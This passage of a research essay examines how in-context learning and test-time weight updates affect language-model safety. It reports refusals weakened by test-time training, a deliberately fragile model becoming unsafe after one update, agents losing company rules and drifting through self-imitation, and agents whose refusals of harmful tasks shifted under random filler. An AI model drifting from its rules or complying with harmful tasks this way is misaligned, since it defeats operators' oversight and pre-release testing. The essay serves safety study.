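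The researchers tested updating the model on its own output only briefly, by having it continue books for 8K tokens. Qwen3 8B assigned higher probability to the resulting text than to text from the full-attention model, and the roughly 20 samples the researchers inspected looked reasonable. Training is also slow, taking 3.4 times as long as for a full-attention model at a sequence length of 8K.

### Safety when the change is in the weights

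When a model's behavior changes because of its context, people can read the text that caused the change. Deleting a misleading document from an agent's history removes its direct influence. Test-time training spreads that influence across many weights, 88 million in a 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E. The operator can restore the starting weights, as these systems usually do after each task. Removing one document's effect while keeping the rest would be much harder, unless the operator saved earlier weights and repeated the later updates.

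A model using TTT-E2E could also lose standing rules. If a company's rule is at the start of a 128K-token context, attention can't reach it from the end, so the model would retain only what the updates had stored in its weights. The retrieval scores give little reason to expect that this would include the rule's exact terms. Repeating the rule every few thousand tokens should fix this, but Tandon and colleagues studied pretrained models without an assistant's rules, so nobody has tested it on this system.

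Weight updates can weaken trained dispositions even when the training text isn't chosen to do so. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that training on only the user's prompt weakened refusals in smaller models, but hardly in the two largest. Training a model on its own output might also strengthen the self-imitation that seems to contribute to drift in agents, because the model would then be trained on its departures from normal behavior as well as having them in its context.

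Weight updates during deployment also make safety testing harder, because a test before release examines only the starting weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2 3B that researchers deliberately trained to be fragile, as an artificial worst case. The model became much less safe after a single update on harmless data, and it was still less safe after hundreds of updates, including updates on data it had never encountered. This shows that good test results can't guarantee safe behavior after an update, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models fail this way.

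### Back to the rare-input argument

According to the rare-input argument, a model with low predictive loss can misbehave only on inputs that were rare in training. This argument treats the model as a fixed predictor. If models learn from context, they are more accurately described as a learning procedure $A$ that turns each context $c$ into a predictor $A(c)$ for what comes next. *When Context Sticks* traces this view to the work on GPT-3, which described pretraining as an outer loop that adjusts the weights and in-context learning as an inner loop that adapts to a task.

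Pretraining selected the in-context learning procedure by how well the resulting predictors did, on average, across the contexts in the training text. It never tested the predictor that results from a week of an agent's logs. Very few training tokens had contexts that long, so a low average loss is little evidence of how well that predictor works.

Pretraining selected in-context learning because it predicted well across an enormous variety of contexts. Almost every document contains names, events or notation that occur nowhere else, and a model can't predict them from memory. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) builds on this idea and credits Chan and colleagues with proposing that the mix of common and rare classes in training data determines whether a model learns in its weights or from its context. Rare material therefore helped produce in-context learning.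 *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise emphasizes that in-context learning depends on what the model saw in pretraining. A model given a strange new context should therefore do mostly what it did in training, which is to infer what kind of text it is reading and continue it.

Most of the cases fit this reply. After many examples of compliance, the most likely continuation is more compliance. Facts from Hitler's life are most likely to appear in a text about him or by him, and a quiz full of false answers will probably have another. Lepori and colleagues' models also continued a random walk much better than they used it for anything else. No model in these cases clearly acquired an aim that its context hadn't suggested.

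The reply implies that model behavior in long contexts is more predictable, but not necessarily safe, because a faithful continuation of a harmful text is still a good prediction. Only post-training discourages such continuations, and the published post-training data consists mostly of short exchanges.

Other cases fit the reply less well. Random filler sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the rate at which agents refused harmful tasks, although meaningless tokens suggest neither refusal nor compliance. Qwen 3.5 followed a formatting rule less often when its context included ten thousand tokens of tool descriptions. These look like failures on unfamiliar inputs, which are consistent with the rare-input argument. Most were losses of ability or of attention to a rule, and newer models such as GPT-5 often avoided them.

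The cases also differ in how much the model learned from the context. The clearest examples of new learning are harmless, such as learning two people's writing styles, an invented dictionary or the layout of a grid. In the harmful cases, the context mostly seems to have brought out behavior that the model already had. For now, this helps testers, who can design contexts to bring out known behaviors. But the forum post *Eliciting bad contexts* points out that it is hard to find such a context when the model behaves well in the current one. As models get better at using what they learn from context, testers will also have to look for behaviors that the model did not have when it was released.
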